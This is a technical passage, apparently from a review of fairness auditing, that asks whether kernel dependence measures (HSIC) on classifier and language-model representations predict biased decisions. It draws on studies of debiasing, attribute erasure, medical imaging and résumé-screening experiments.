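The last step holds because an inner product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. With two groups of equal size, MMD is √(8·HSIC), so a low HSIC limits the gap between the groups' average scores for every function of a given norm.

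How much the bound limits the gap in average scores depends on B. If MMD is 0.01, the bound allows a gap of up to 0.01 when B = 1 and up to 0.5 when B = 50. Once B reaches 100, the bound is no help for scores between 0 and 1, because their averages can't differ by more than 1 anyway.

The MMD is about 0.01 in the three 768-coordinate examples. In the example with correlated pairs, a classifier can give a positive decision to nearly everyone in one group and almost no one in the other. A function in the kernel's space needs a norm of nearly 100 to separate the two groups' scores by that much, but ordinary training does not stop a network from learning an equivalent rule.

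B is rarely known for a real network. The final layer, or head, usually computes a linear score w·z. This score is not in a Gaussian kernel's function space, because a function of norm B in that space never exceeds B in absolute value, while a linear score can grow without limit. A linear kernel's space does contain the score, with B equal to the length of w. But an auditor who knows w doesn't need the bound and can calculate the gap exactly as w·(m₁ − m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the groups' mean vectors.

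Decisions also depend on the threshold. Suppose the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the group averages are half a standard deviation apart. With a threshold midway between the averages, 60% of one group and 40% of the other get a positive decision. With a threshold two standard deviations above the midpoint, the rates are 4.0% and 1.2%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 3, but the ratio between the rates grows from 1.5 to 3.3.

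Conversely, a large HSIC guarantees that some unfair decision rule exists, though the deployed classifier may use a different one. The accuracy bound given earlier implies a rule with a parity gap of at least 2√HSIC, which is 20 percentage points when HSIC is 0.01.

HSIC can therefore rank two classifiers in the wrong order. Take two representations with 768 independent coordinates, and set the bandwidth to the typical distance:

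- In one, the groups differ by four standard deviations in a coordinate that the classifier ignores. HSIC is about 0.0008 and the parity gap is zero.
- In the other, the groups differ by half a standard deviation in the only coordinate that the classifier uses. HSIC is about 0.000012 and the parity gap is 20 points.

The fair classifier has about 64 times the HSIC of the unfair one. Nearly all the evidence on how often real classifiers behave like this comes from studies that used probes instead of HSIC.

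### Comparing debiased language classifiers

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) make the most direct comparison in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*. They applied seven debiasing methods and ordinary training to two tasks: predicting the sentiment of tweets, with dialect as a stand-in for race, and predicting occupations from biographies. They trained a neural-network probe on each model's final hidden layer. They also measured each model's gap in true-positive rates between groups, combining the classes with a root mean square. The table shows six of the eight methods, averaged over five runs.

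| Method | Probe, tweets | Gap, tweets | Probe, biographies | Gap, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| INLP | 86.7% | 14.4 | 97.6% | 11.4 |
| Three adversaries | 78.8% | 9.6 | 88.6% | 9.4 |
| FairBatch | 88.4% | 9.4 | 98.0% | 10.5 |
| Gate | 100% | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 |
| Contrastive | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |

FairBatch changes how often training draws examples from each group, and Gate gives the model the protected attribute while balancing the training data. Both made decisions much more equal without hiding the attribute. The contrastive method, which trains the model to mix the groups' representations, hid the attribute best. But on the biographies, it left a slightly larger gap between the groups' decisions than ordinary training did.

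Shen and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of fairness are uncorrelated. They reported correlations of 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on the biographies, where a positive value means that a more readable attribute goes with a larger gap. To calculate these, they fitted a normal distribution to each method's runs, sorted the methods into five groups and drew 20,000 random points per group. The random points add no information to the original 40 runs per task, which compare only eight methods. The correlations across the eight methods' averages are 0.10 and −0.58, and with so few methods even −0.58 could easily be due to chance.

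The correlations also depend on which methods are included, because FairBatch and Gate target decisions rather than representations. With only ordinary training and the four methods that try to remove the attribute from the representation, the correlations are 0.48 on the tweets and −0.37 on the biographies. The study shows that decisions can be fairly equal even when the attribute can be read from the representation, but it is too small to show whether this is usually the case.

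The conflict between overall independence and equalized odds makes the biography result less surprising. The contrastive method is meant to produce overall independence, but the gap in the table is in true-positive rates. The same mismatch widened the equalized-odds gap in Parikh and colleagues' Dutch census data. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because a second contrastive method that mixes the groups within each occupation did no better (a gap of 14.8). Shen and colleagues suspect that contrastive training struggles with 28 occupations. When they reduced the task to two, the version that mixes the groups overall was competitive with the other methods.

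*On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023), also often cited on this question, measured how strongly 13 language models associate "he" and "she" with different occupations, not residual dependence. It measured fairness by comparing how well the models' guesses for a missing word matched the answers of men and of women. It reported only the sign of each correlation between bias and fairness. Its published scores give a correlation of about −0.04 between the size of one bias measure, based on word probabilities, and the size of the gap in precision between men and women. With 13 models, only correlations stronger than about 0.55 would be statistically significant.

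They also give a reason to expect no relationship. Suppose people in the south often use the word "northern" negatively, and people in the north hardly use it. Correcting the model's negative association with "northern" then changes its accuracy on text by southerners but not on text by northerners. This argument is about words that refer to a group, whereas A in an HSIC audit describes the person whose data the model is processing, so the study provides little evidence about whether dependence between Z and A matters.

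### Bias that returns after retraining

A classifier can make roughly equal decisions across groups because its head compensates for information about the protected attribute in the representation. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) tested what happens when someone later replaces the head.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to predict occupations from biographies, using either the original training data or one of three debiased versions. They then measured how much the representation compresses the gender labels. A compression of 4 means that using the representation cuts the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to a quarter. Unlike a probe's final accuracy, this measure also reflects how much data the probe needs to learn the attribute.

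Finally, they froze the representation and trained a new head on the original data. The last two columns show the correlation across occupations between the gender gap in true-positive rates and the share of women. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the same measure.

| Training data | Compression of gender | Correlation, original head | Correlation, new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
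| Fewer examples, equal numbers of men and women | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Repeated examples, equal numbers of men and women | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Discarding examples until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women reduced the bias most, but hardly changed how readable gender was. Most of the bias returned with the new head. Orgad and colleagues confirmed that the head alone can reduce the bias by training one on equal numbers of men and women without fine-tuning RoBERTa. The correlation was then 0.15 with the same representation.

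Gender was least readable after names and gendered words were removed, and that model's bias barely changed when it got a new head. But its bias was already high, so on this measure it ended up no fairer than the model trained on fewer examples, even though its compression was less than half as large. Compression therefore predicted how much bias would return better than it predicted the final amount of bias.

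Across all the occupation models, compression explained 5% of the variation in the total gap in true-positive rates with the original heads and 45% with new heads trained on the original data. Measuring the representation is thus more informative about classifiers that someone might build on it than about the one already in use.

The relationship was much stronger in their other task, coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to). Here the probe predicted whether an occupation is stereotypically male or female from the representation of its name. Compression explained 82% of the variation in the performance gap between sentences that fit the stereotypes and those that contradict them. A test of word associations, similar to those in Cabello and colleagues' study, explained only 25%.

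However, the 82% comes mostly from the difference between models trained on two kinds of data. Models that also saw copies of the sentences with the genders swapped had a compression of about 1.5 and a gap of about 2.4 points, compared with about 2.0 and about 7 points for models that did not. Because this one change to the data lowered both numbers, the 82% does not show that compression would predict the gap among models trained on similar data.

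### Medical images: encoded but not used

Medical imaging researchers have asked the same question about diagnosis. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, cite Glocker and colleagues (2023) for evidence that chest X-ray models encode protected characteristics in ways that relate to performance gaps. They also cite Yang and colleagues (2024) for the finding that fairness gaps do not necessarily carry over from one hospital to another. If so, an audit's results at one hospital may not apply at another that uses the same model.

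*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou et al., 2025) provides a cleaner comparison, because it varied only the relationship between the attribute and the outcome in the training data. In one task, networks detected fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. In the most biased training set, 9,950 of the 10,000 images came from men without the condition or women with it, and only 50 came from men with it or women without it. A network can do very well on such data by recognising sex. The balanced training set had 2,500 images for each combination. Two further tasks were recognising blond hair in celebrity photos and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

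Accuracy in the worst-off combination of outcome and sex was substantially higher with balanced training. Yet linear probes on the last layer before the output recovered sex almost as well as before in most cases:

| Task and network | Probe AUROC for sex, biased training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, ResNet50 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| Blond hair, InceptionV3 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| Chest X-ray, ResNet50 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
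| Chest X-ray, InceptionV3 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
| Brain scan, ResNet50 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

Except for one of the X-ray networks, the probes hardly distinguished a network that relied heavily on sex from one that did not. When Achara and colleagues removed the direction that encodes sex from the biased networks, classification performance did not change. A probe may detect sex from a direction that the classification head does not use, or the head may get the same information from other directions.

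HSIC might have predicted unfair decisions better than the probes did here. When 99.5% of the training images fit the pattern, separating the outcomes means separating men from women, so sex probably accounts for much of the distance between people's vectors. With balanced training, sex could remain readable from a direction with little variance. A probe can rescale such a direction and reach almost the same AUROC, but HSIC gives it little weight. This weighting by variance, which makes HSIC miss some readable attributes, could therefore make it more sensitive to the ones that shape a model's decisions. Achara and colleagues did not measure HSIC, so this is a guess.

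Their own method, OSCAR, ranks the regions of an image by their importance to each of three networks: the audited network, one trained to recognise sex, and one trained on balanced data. It then correlates the audited network's ranking with the sex network's, controlling for the balanced network's ranking. For the most biased networks, this correlation was between 0.76 and 0.97. In the celebrity photos and chest X-rays, it fell towards zero or below as the training data became more balanced, while the probe results mostly stayed high. The method needs two extra networks and roughly aligned images, and two networks can rely on the same regions without using the same information.

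### Removing the attribute from the representation

Models that encode an attribute more strongly may also differ in training data, size or accuracy, so a correlation across models cannot show whether removing the attribute would make decisions fairer. Testing this requires changing the representation within one model.

Askari and Golnari used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from chest X-ray vectors produced by two pretrained models, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO. They then trained new neural-network heads to diagnose disease. They measured underdiagnosis, the rate at which a classifier labels people with disease as healthy, and compared each group's rate with that of the largest group, which for age was patients aged 60 to 80.

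| Group | BiomedCLIP gap, before → after | RAD-DINO gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 16.7 → 5.4 points | 13.6 → 10.1 points |
| 40 to 60 | 8.6 → 3.5 points | 6.9 → 5.1 points |
| Black patients, compared with white | 9.5 → 4.4 points | 10.6 → 9.6 points |

Erasure reduced the gap for patients under 40 in all three repetitions with BiomedCLIP, while lowering diagnostic AUROC by about 0.02. A likely reason is that young patients more often have healthy X-rays, so a classifier that can detect age may label their ambiguous images as healthy. For patients over 80, though, the BiomedCLIP gap changed from −2.7 to +3.5 points, turning an advantage into a disadvantage. The change for Black patients was too uncertain to establish an improvement.

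After erasure, a neural-network probe's AUROC for age fell from 0.820 to 0.561 with BiomedCLIP, but only from 0.853 to 0.692 with RAD-DINO. The gaps also shrank less with RAD-DINO. This fits the idea that removing more information shrinks the gaps more, though two pretrained models are not enough to establish a pattern.

Within one model, the more strongly encoded attribute can have the smaller underdiagnosis gap. RAD-DINO encoded sex almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998, yet the gap between the sexes was close to zero. It encoded age less strongly, but the gap between age groups was large. An auditor who ranked attributes by how strongly the model encoded them would have prioritized sex over age.

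Askari and Golnari use "leakage" to mean membership inference, an attacker's ability to tell whether a patient's records were in the training data, which is unrelated to recovering A from Z. Erasing demographic information left that ability almost unchanged. With neural-network heads on RAD-DINO, for example, the attacker's AUROC was 0.907 before and 0.913 after. A reader who confused the two meanings could wrongly conclude that LEACE had failed to remove any demographic information.

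A larger set of experiments gives less support for removing attributes. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) did 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and eye scans, comparing ordinary training with methods that remove the attribute during training. They measured accuracy within each group rather than the gap between groups, because worse results for the better-off group can also shrink the gap.

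When the training and test data came from the same distribution, adversarial removal left accuracy unchanged or lowered it in both groups. Jones and colleagues also prove that it cannot help in this case, under certain assumptions. Their argument has three steps:

1. Ordinary training keeps exactly the information that helps predict the outcome in the training data.
2. If the resulting representation encodes the attribute, then information about the attribute must help predict the outcome there.
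3. If the test data follow the same distribution, that information helps there too, and removing it loses something useful.

The assumption in step 1 is doubtful. Achara and colleagues' X-ray networks still encoded sex after balanced training, even though sex no longer helped predict the outcome. Networks evidently keep information that does not improve their predictions. Removing it need not lower accuracy, but would not raise it either, so the practical conclusion still holds.

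Jones and colleagues then biased one group's training data by dropping some of its examples, mislabelling some or altering its images, and tested on data without the bias. Adversarial removal raised the affected group's accuracy when they had altered the images and the attribute was easy to recognise. It helped little with the other two kinds of bias, and it lowered accuracy in both groups when the attribute was hard to recognise. The benefit of removing an attribute thus depended on how the bias had entered the data, which cannot be determined by measuring dependence in Z.

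### What happened to decisions when training lowered HSIC

Akbari and colleagues measured output gaps before and after applying Obliviator, their HSIC-based erasure method. They did not report HSIC values alongside the gaps, so their results show how the gaps changed when training lowered HSIC, but not how well a given HSIC value predicts a gap.

| Data | Parity gap, before → after | True-positive-rate gap, before → after |
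|---|---|---|
| Biographies, BERT | 2.04 → 1.47 points | 15.7 → 4.6 points |
| Biographies, DeepSeek | 2.05 → 1.20 points | 15.2 → 6.6 points |
| Tweets that may mention a user | 21.9 → 0.6 points | 21.1 → 4.2 points |

The parity gap for the biographies was small from the start because it is averaged over 28 occupations, most of which the classifier rarely predicts. The drop in the true-positive-rate gap is more notable because Obliviator is designed to make representations independent of gender overall, which can widen this gap when the share of women differs between occupations. The gap probably narrowed here because the original representations also encoded gender strongly among people with the same occupation.

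Akbari and colleagues also followed the gaps as erasure progressed in the sentiment experiment described earlier. These figures are for the version with 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones in African-American English:

| Probe accuracy for race | Sentiment accuracy | Parity gap | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 72.4% | 37.5 points | 38.2 points |
| 75% | 70.4% | 22.9 points | 23.5 points |
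| 65% | 64.1% | 2.0 points | 9.2 points |
| 55% | 57.8% | 6.7 points | 9.2 points |

Both gaps were much smaller by the time the probe's accuracy had fallen to 65%. Further erasure lowered sentiment accuracy by another six points, left the true-positive-rate gap unchanged and increased the parity gap. Some of the earlier improvement may have come from the loss of sentiment accuracy, because a classifier whose predictions are nearly random treats everyone similarly.

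When each dialect had equal shares of the happy and sad tweets, the parity gap fell from 10.8 to 2.4 points, but the true-positive-rate gap fell only from 13.6 to 9.1. A short calculation suggests why. If happy and sad tweets are equally common in both groups' test data, then

(true-positive-rate gap)² = (parity gap)² + (accuracy gap)²

where the accuracy gap is the difference in overall accuracy between the two groups. The published figures imply an accuracy gap of about 8.3 points before erasure and 8.8 points afterwards. Lowering HSIC made the classifier predict "happy" about equally often for both dialects, but it remained just as much better at understanding one of them. This is a mild version of the exclusive-or case, and an overall HSIC test would not be expected to detect it.

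FairSplit showed the opposite mismatch in the attractiveness task, where the parity gap shrank but gender stayed readable.

No published study seems to have measured HSIC in the representations of many classifiers and correlated it with their output gaps. Such a study would need to use the same layer, kernel and bandwidth rule for every model, and take both measurements on held-out people. It would have to calculate HSIC overall and within outcome groups, since the two relate to different gaps. It should also measure the gaps twice, once with each model's own head and once with a new head trained on the original data, because Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that HSIC would predict the second set of gaps better than the first.

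## Does residual dependence predict biased outputs from language models?

A classifier's head usually reads one vector per person, but a generative language model computes a vector for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer. The Llama model studied in *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) has 28 layers, so it computes 28,000 vectors for a 1,000-token résumé, and HSIC can differ at each one.

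Language models also receive protected attributes less directly. Few prompts state an applicant's race, but a first name, a college or a style of writing can suggest it. The same model is used for many tasks, so a vector that reveals gender is harmless when a user wants an email signed with the right name, but may be harmful when an employer wants a hiring recommendation. An audit result is therefore specific to a kind of prompt, as well as to a layer and a token.

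The main studies of bias inside language models measure how far activations (the numbers in these vectors) lie along some direction, or how accurately a probe can predict an attribute from them. They do not report HSIC. A real difference between groups on either measure proves that the activations depend on the attribute, but it doesn't determine how large HSIC would be, so these studies give only indirect evidence about HSIC.

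In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) apply HSIC to language models, though their purpose is to make the models forget memorised text. They train a model to lower the HSIC between its final-layer vectors and the tokens that actually follow in the text. They prove that the share of tokens the model predicts correctly exceeds a guessing baseline by at most C·√HSIC. The factor C measures how abruptly predictions change between nearby vectors, and resembles the norm B in the bound on classifiers' scores. In models with up to seven billion parameters, C never grew enough to cancel the fall in HSIC.

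That is encouraging, but the model uses its final-layer vector to predict the next token, so most of the vector's dependence on that token affects the output. The vector's dependence on an applicant's gender may not affect the output at all.

### Editing race and gender in a hiring task

The strongest evidence that internal encoding matters comes from a hiring experiment. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés, varied the names to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. The prompts also told the models not to discriminate. With short prompts like those in earlier studies, interview rates hardly differed between groups.

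Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' written reasoning, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal.

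To reduce the gaps, they edited the activations of four open models:

1. Using a separate set of synthetic decision prompts, average each group's activations at each layer and take the difference.
2. Divide each coordinate of the difference by its standard deviation, then scale the result to length one. This gives a direction u.
3. While the model reads a résumé, replace each activation v with v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u, where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average projections onto u.

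After the edit, every activation has the same projection onto u. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for race and gender at every layer and token. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1 point. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

Removing the race direction, which came from different data, also reduced the gap between résumés whose only signal of race was a college. Some listed an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, and others listed one from Georgetown or Emory. The reduction makes it more likely that the models had inferred race from the college, although colleges also differ in prestige.

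The experiment shows that information along these directions contributed to biased decisions, but not that the amount of dependence predicts the size of the gap. The short prompts contained the same names, so race could probably be decoded from the models' representations there too, and the added context changed whether it affected the answer. An HSIC test would probably have rejected independence in both settings.

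The edited activations may also still depend on race. The edit removes one direction per attribute. Because of the division in step 2, that direction is generally not parallel to the difference between the groups' means, so even the means can still differ. Karvonen and Marks did not measure the remaining dependence, so an HSIC test might still reject independence for a model whose decisions had become nearly equal across groups.

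### Differences that barely appear in outputs

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for demographic differences in the activations of models whose outputs showed few. Their expertise direction is the difference between the mean activation over sentences in which a user claims expertise and the mean over sentences in which a user admits to being a beginner. A prompt's expertise score is the projection of its last token's middle-layer activation onto this direction.

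The prompts were job-related questions from 20 occupations, followed by a statement such as "I'm a woman". Gemma-2-2B's scores were higher for users described as White or Black than for those described as Hispanic or Asian. Gemma-2-9B's scores were high for low-income, Hispanic and Black users. The reading level of the answers hardly varied with race or gender but varied with income in all three models tested. A caption in the same paper describes the differences between race and gender groups as not significant, so the evidence on race and gender is less firm than these results suggest.

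They then tested whether the direction affects decisions by adding it to or subtracting it from activations while models judged résumés for an IT job. The table shows the percentage of candidates hired.

| Model | Direction subtracted | No change | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

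The direction can change decisions. But hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender, and according to the paper's appendix, neither did the expertise scores in this task. The experiment therefore shows that a large enough difference in expertise scores could affect hiring, but it does not show that such a difference exists between demographic groups.

The results for Llama-3-8B show that reading activations without changing them can be misleading. Adding the direction raised the hiring rate, yet rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones. An auditor who only compared the scores would have concluded that the direction worked against candidates.

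An HSIC audit can usefully test a single relevant quantity instead of the full activation vector. When the prompt states that the user is a woman, the full vector will almost certainly depend on gender, whether or not the model treats her as less expert. Testing only the expertise score against gender is more specific and avoids the problems of high-dimensional vectors. The auditor can also report which group scored higher.

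### Less encoding of race, more bias

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that a model that encoded race less was more biased, the opposite of what we would expect if encoding race caused bias in a simple way. They compared the base version of Llama 3, which has only learned to predict text, with the aligned version, which was trained further to be helpful and safe. In explicit prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In implicit prompts, they asked it to pair such words itself.

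In the 70-billion-parameter model, alignment reduced biased answers to explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised biased answers to implicit prompts from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random pairing would give 50% on the implicit prompts.

To find out why, Sun and colleagues copied the eight-billion-parameter model's activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts into a question about whether a word referred to race or colour. Activations from the aligned model shifted the answer towards colour, while those from the base model did not strongly favour either answer. The aligned model represented race when the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake. With those prompts, the larger aligned model's implicit bias was only 38.5%. Their explanation is that alignment suppresses biased answers only when the model represents the subject as race.

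Two interventions on the smaller aligned model support this. Replacing the activations for the two words with activations from a text explicitly about race lowered implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treat the words as racial lowered it to 42.4%. The second result is harder to interpret because the examples also contained statements about racial disparities, which could have changed the model's answers directly.

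This study examines the meaning of two words rather than the attributes of people, which are the subject of an HSIC audit, but it still shows a limit of HSIC. Any working model has to distinguish "black" from "white", so HSIC between the activations and the words would be high whether the model represented the words as races or as colours. The study also shows that having less information about race does not always make a model safer, because the model may need that information to avoid a biased answer.

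### Encoding, association and decisions

An attribute can be readable without affecting what a model writes. Van Koevering and Field took 427 requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters from a collection of real conversations. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles, one with features that linguists associate with women, such as hedges, tag questions and "we" instead of "I", and one with features associated with men. The researchers also added an instruction to sign off with a man's or a woman's name.

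The name's gender had no significant effect on the complexity of the response, but the writing style did. Requests in the women-associated style received plainer and less formal text. In the Llama model, linear probes classified the style with 98.8% accuracy and the name's gender with 71.7%.

The attribute that was encoded better was also the one that changed outputs, but two attributes are too few to establish a pattern. The style probe only had to detect hedges and similar features that GPT-4 had inserted, so its accuracy is unsurprising. The output results for names also appear to come from GPT-4, which is not the model that was probed.

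The size of an internal change can be a poor guide to its effects. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared a model's activations for standard American English with those for altered versions of the same text. Similarity varied across layers in much the same way whether the alteration was a rewrite in African American Vernacular English, added noise or translation. But on one benchmark, the dialect rewrite lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, while the other changes lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. HSIC is also computed from similarities, so it might rate these changes as roughly equal.

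*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this link for social class in eight models. The models were given Chilean surnames and asked to divide 100 points among universities or schools of different status. They gave high-status institutions between 6 and 62 more points for surnames typical of the elite than for common surnames. The models also scored synthetic profiles for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with only the name changed. For five models, the effect of an elite surname on these scores was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation.

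Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.63). With so few models, a standard 95% interval for this correlation is wide, from about −0.59 to 0.79, and rules out very little. The effects on decisions were also so small that there was hardly any variation to predict. The study measured associations from the models' answers to a question and did not examine activations. The study does show that a model can express a strong stereotype when asked but hardly apply it in a structured decision.

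In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) examined models' internal units as well as their outputs. Three models had to infer patients' race from sentences in clinical notes that mentioned only a language or a country. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Hu and colleagues identified two sets of internal units linked to the category Asian, one from explicit mentions of race and one from indirect cues such as countries. The indirect set was more active when Llama made this error, but forcing the explicit set to strongly negative values corrected more of the errors.

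So high activation was not a reliable sign of influence. Probes for explicit mentions of race picked up terms such as "African", while probes for indirect cues picked up places such as Haiti. An HSIC audit on prompts that state race may therefore reveal little about prompts that only imply it. Since the task was to name the patient's race, the study doesn't show whether the same units affect diagnoses or treatment.

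The best evidence for a link between stereotypes and decisions comes from changing models' stereotypes. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, trained three models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. In Llama-3.1, the gap between the two probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06. They then used the models to predict income, employment and credit risk from personal records, and compared the gaps between the sexes in accuracy, parity and equalized odds.

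Arzaghi and colleagues found that 23 of the 27 gaps shrank when they fine-tuned the models as classifiers, and 24 of 27 shrank when they used the models only to produce vectors for a simple classifier. Many of the improvements were small. On the income data, the fine-tuned classifiers' parity gaps fell by 0.005 to 0.011, but for Llama on the credit data, the equalized-odds gap grew from 0.13 to 0.24. These results suggest that training a stereotype out of a model can make later decisions somewhat fairer. The researchers did not measure how strongly the activations depended on sex. The records still stated each person's sex, so HSIC could have stayed the same.

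### HSIC has no sign

Even when dependence affects decisions, HSIC does not show which group benefits. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) provides an example. It tested 14 models, each on 24,024 pairs of applications for real job postings. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans.

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced White-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-named candidates. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-named candidates. Nine favoured Black-named candidates, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The evidence for a reversal between generations depends on a single early model, but the difference in direction between that model and the later ones is clear.

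HSIC between the yes-or-no decision and race is easy to work out here. With kernels that are 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise, and equal numbers in both groups, it is d²/4, where d is the gap as a fraction:

| Model | Gap | HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 points in favour of White names | 0.00011 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.01 points in favour of Black names | 0.00023 |

An auditor who tracked only HSIC would conclude that bias had doubled and miss that it had changed direction. If bias went from 2 points in favour of one group to 2 points in favour of the other, HSIC would stay the same. This also applies to activations, because swapping the two group labels does not change HSIC.

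It is risky to guess from history which group a model will favour. Both hiring studies found recent models that favoured Black and female candidates, whereas field experiments have found that human recruiters disfavour Black candidates. The auditor can get some information about the direction of bias from the witness function, by checking whether its value for each résumé rises or falls with the model's probability of answering yes. Reporting the signed gap in decisions between groups is simpler and more informative.

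### Choosing the layer and the token

A model that reads names has to encode them, because each name determines its own vector at the first layer and the model needs to carry that information forward to write the name later. The theorem by Cerrato and colleagues about networks that lose no information supports the same conclusion. An auditor who searches every layer and token will therefore find dependence even in a model that never discriminates.

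An HSIC of zero is just as easy to obtain. These models read text from left to right, so a token's vector cannot depend on anything that comes after it. If two résumés differ only in a name, the vectors for all tokens before the name are identical, and HSIC there is exactly zero. A developer could truthfully report that result, but it would not show whether the model's outputs are biased.

Names also complicate the permutation test, much as several records from one person do. Suppose an audit uses ten names typical of women and ten typical of men, each on 100 résumés. If the model merely distinguishes the 20 names, its activations reveal gender in this sample, because each name belongs to only one group. A permutation test that shuffles labels across résumés would then reject independence even if the model represented nothing that women's names had in common. The auditor should instead shuffle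 the gender labels across the 20 names. There are 92,378 ways to split the names into two equal groups, which is enough for a small p-value.

The same problem affects probes. Van Koevering and Field used the ten most common names for each gender and described ordinary cross-validation, which splits the data at random. The same names probably appeared in both training and test data, so their probe may have recognised individual names.

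For a one-word answer, there is a good argument for testing the final-layer vector at the last token of the prompt, because the model computes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from that vector alone. If the vector is independent of race, so is the answer. Shkabrii and colleagues penalise HSIC at the final layer for the same reason. As with classifiers, the answer can be independent of race even when the vector is not.

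For longer answers, no single vector gives this guarantee. Each new token draws on the vectors at earlier positions, so information about race can bypass the vector the auditor tested. Averaging over all tokens, as Hu and colleagues and Van Koevering and Field did for their probes, covers the whole text but dilutes local differences. If only one vector in 1,000 differs between the groups, the difference in the averages is a thousandth as large, and HSIC with a linear kernel is a millionth as large. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) describes "thinking tokens" in its subtitle as information peaks in a model's reasoning, so an average may also hide tokens that matter more than others.

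The studies also differ on which layers matter. Fuentes and Mueller used a middle layer because earlier research had found abstract concepts there. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, replacing activations worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18 of 32. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, so their results do not show which ones were responsible.

An auditor can justify the choice of layer and token by intervening on the model. The auditor runs the model on two résumés that differ only in the name, copies the activation at the chosen layer and token from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's answer moves towards the first's. If it does, information at that location affects decisions, and dependence there deserves attention. If nothing changes, a high HSIC there is little evidence about the model's behaviour on this task. The auditor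 should choose the location using separate prompts, before calculating HSIC on the audit sample.

### Comparison with paired-input tests

A paired-input test changes one cue, such as a name, and compares the model's outputs. It requires no access to activations, so outsiders can apply it to closed models. It also measures the direction of the difference and its size in meaningful units, and it shows that the changed cue caused the difference.

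Pairing makes these tests precise. For GPT-3.5-turbo, Gao and colleagues found 953 pairs in which only the White-named candidate advanced and 443 in which only the Black-named one did. In the other 22,628 pairs, both candidates received the same decision. The gap in advancement rates is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.15 points. Two unrelated samples of the same size would have given a standard error three times as large if about half of the candidates had advanced.

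A paired test's main weakness is that it covers only the cues and prompts the auditor thinks of. Swapping names in Van Koevering and Field's requests would have suggested that the model treated men and women alike, because the difference came from writing style. An auditor using only the short prompts in Karvonen and Marks's study would have passed models that showed large gaps once the prompt described a company.

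Yes-or-no answers can also hide changes in a model's probabilities. If a different name lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.6, a model set to give its most likely answer still outputs "yes". With a slightly weaker résumé, the same name change might switch the answer to "no". Auditors can detect these changes by comparing the probabilities, if the provider reveals them.

An auditor can use HSIC on activations without knowing which cue signals the protected attribute. With real applications and reliable labels, it can detect dependence that comes from names, colleges, writing style or a combination of them. But it also detects differences in qualifications or occupation that are related to the attribute, which a paired test holds constant. Rejecting independence on real applications therefore needs more investigation than finding a gap between paired applications.

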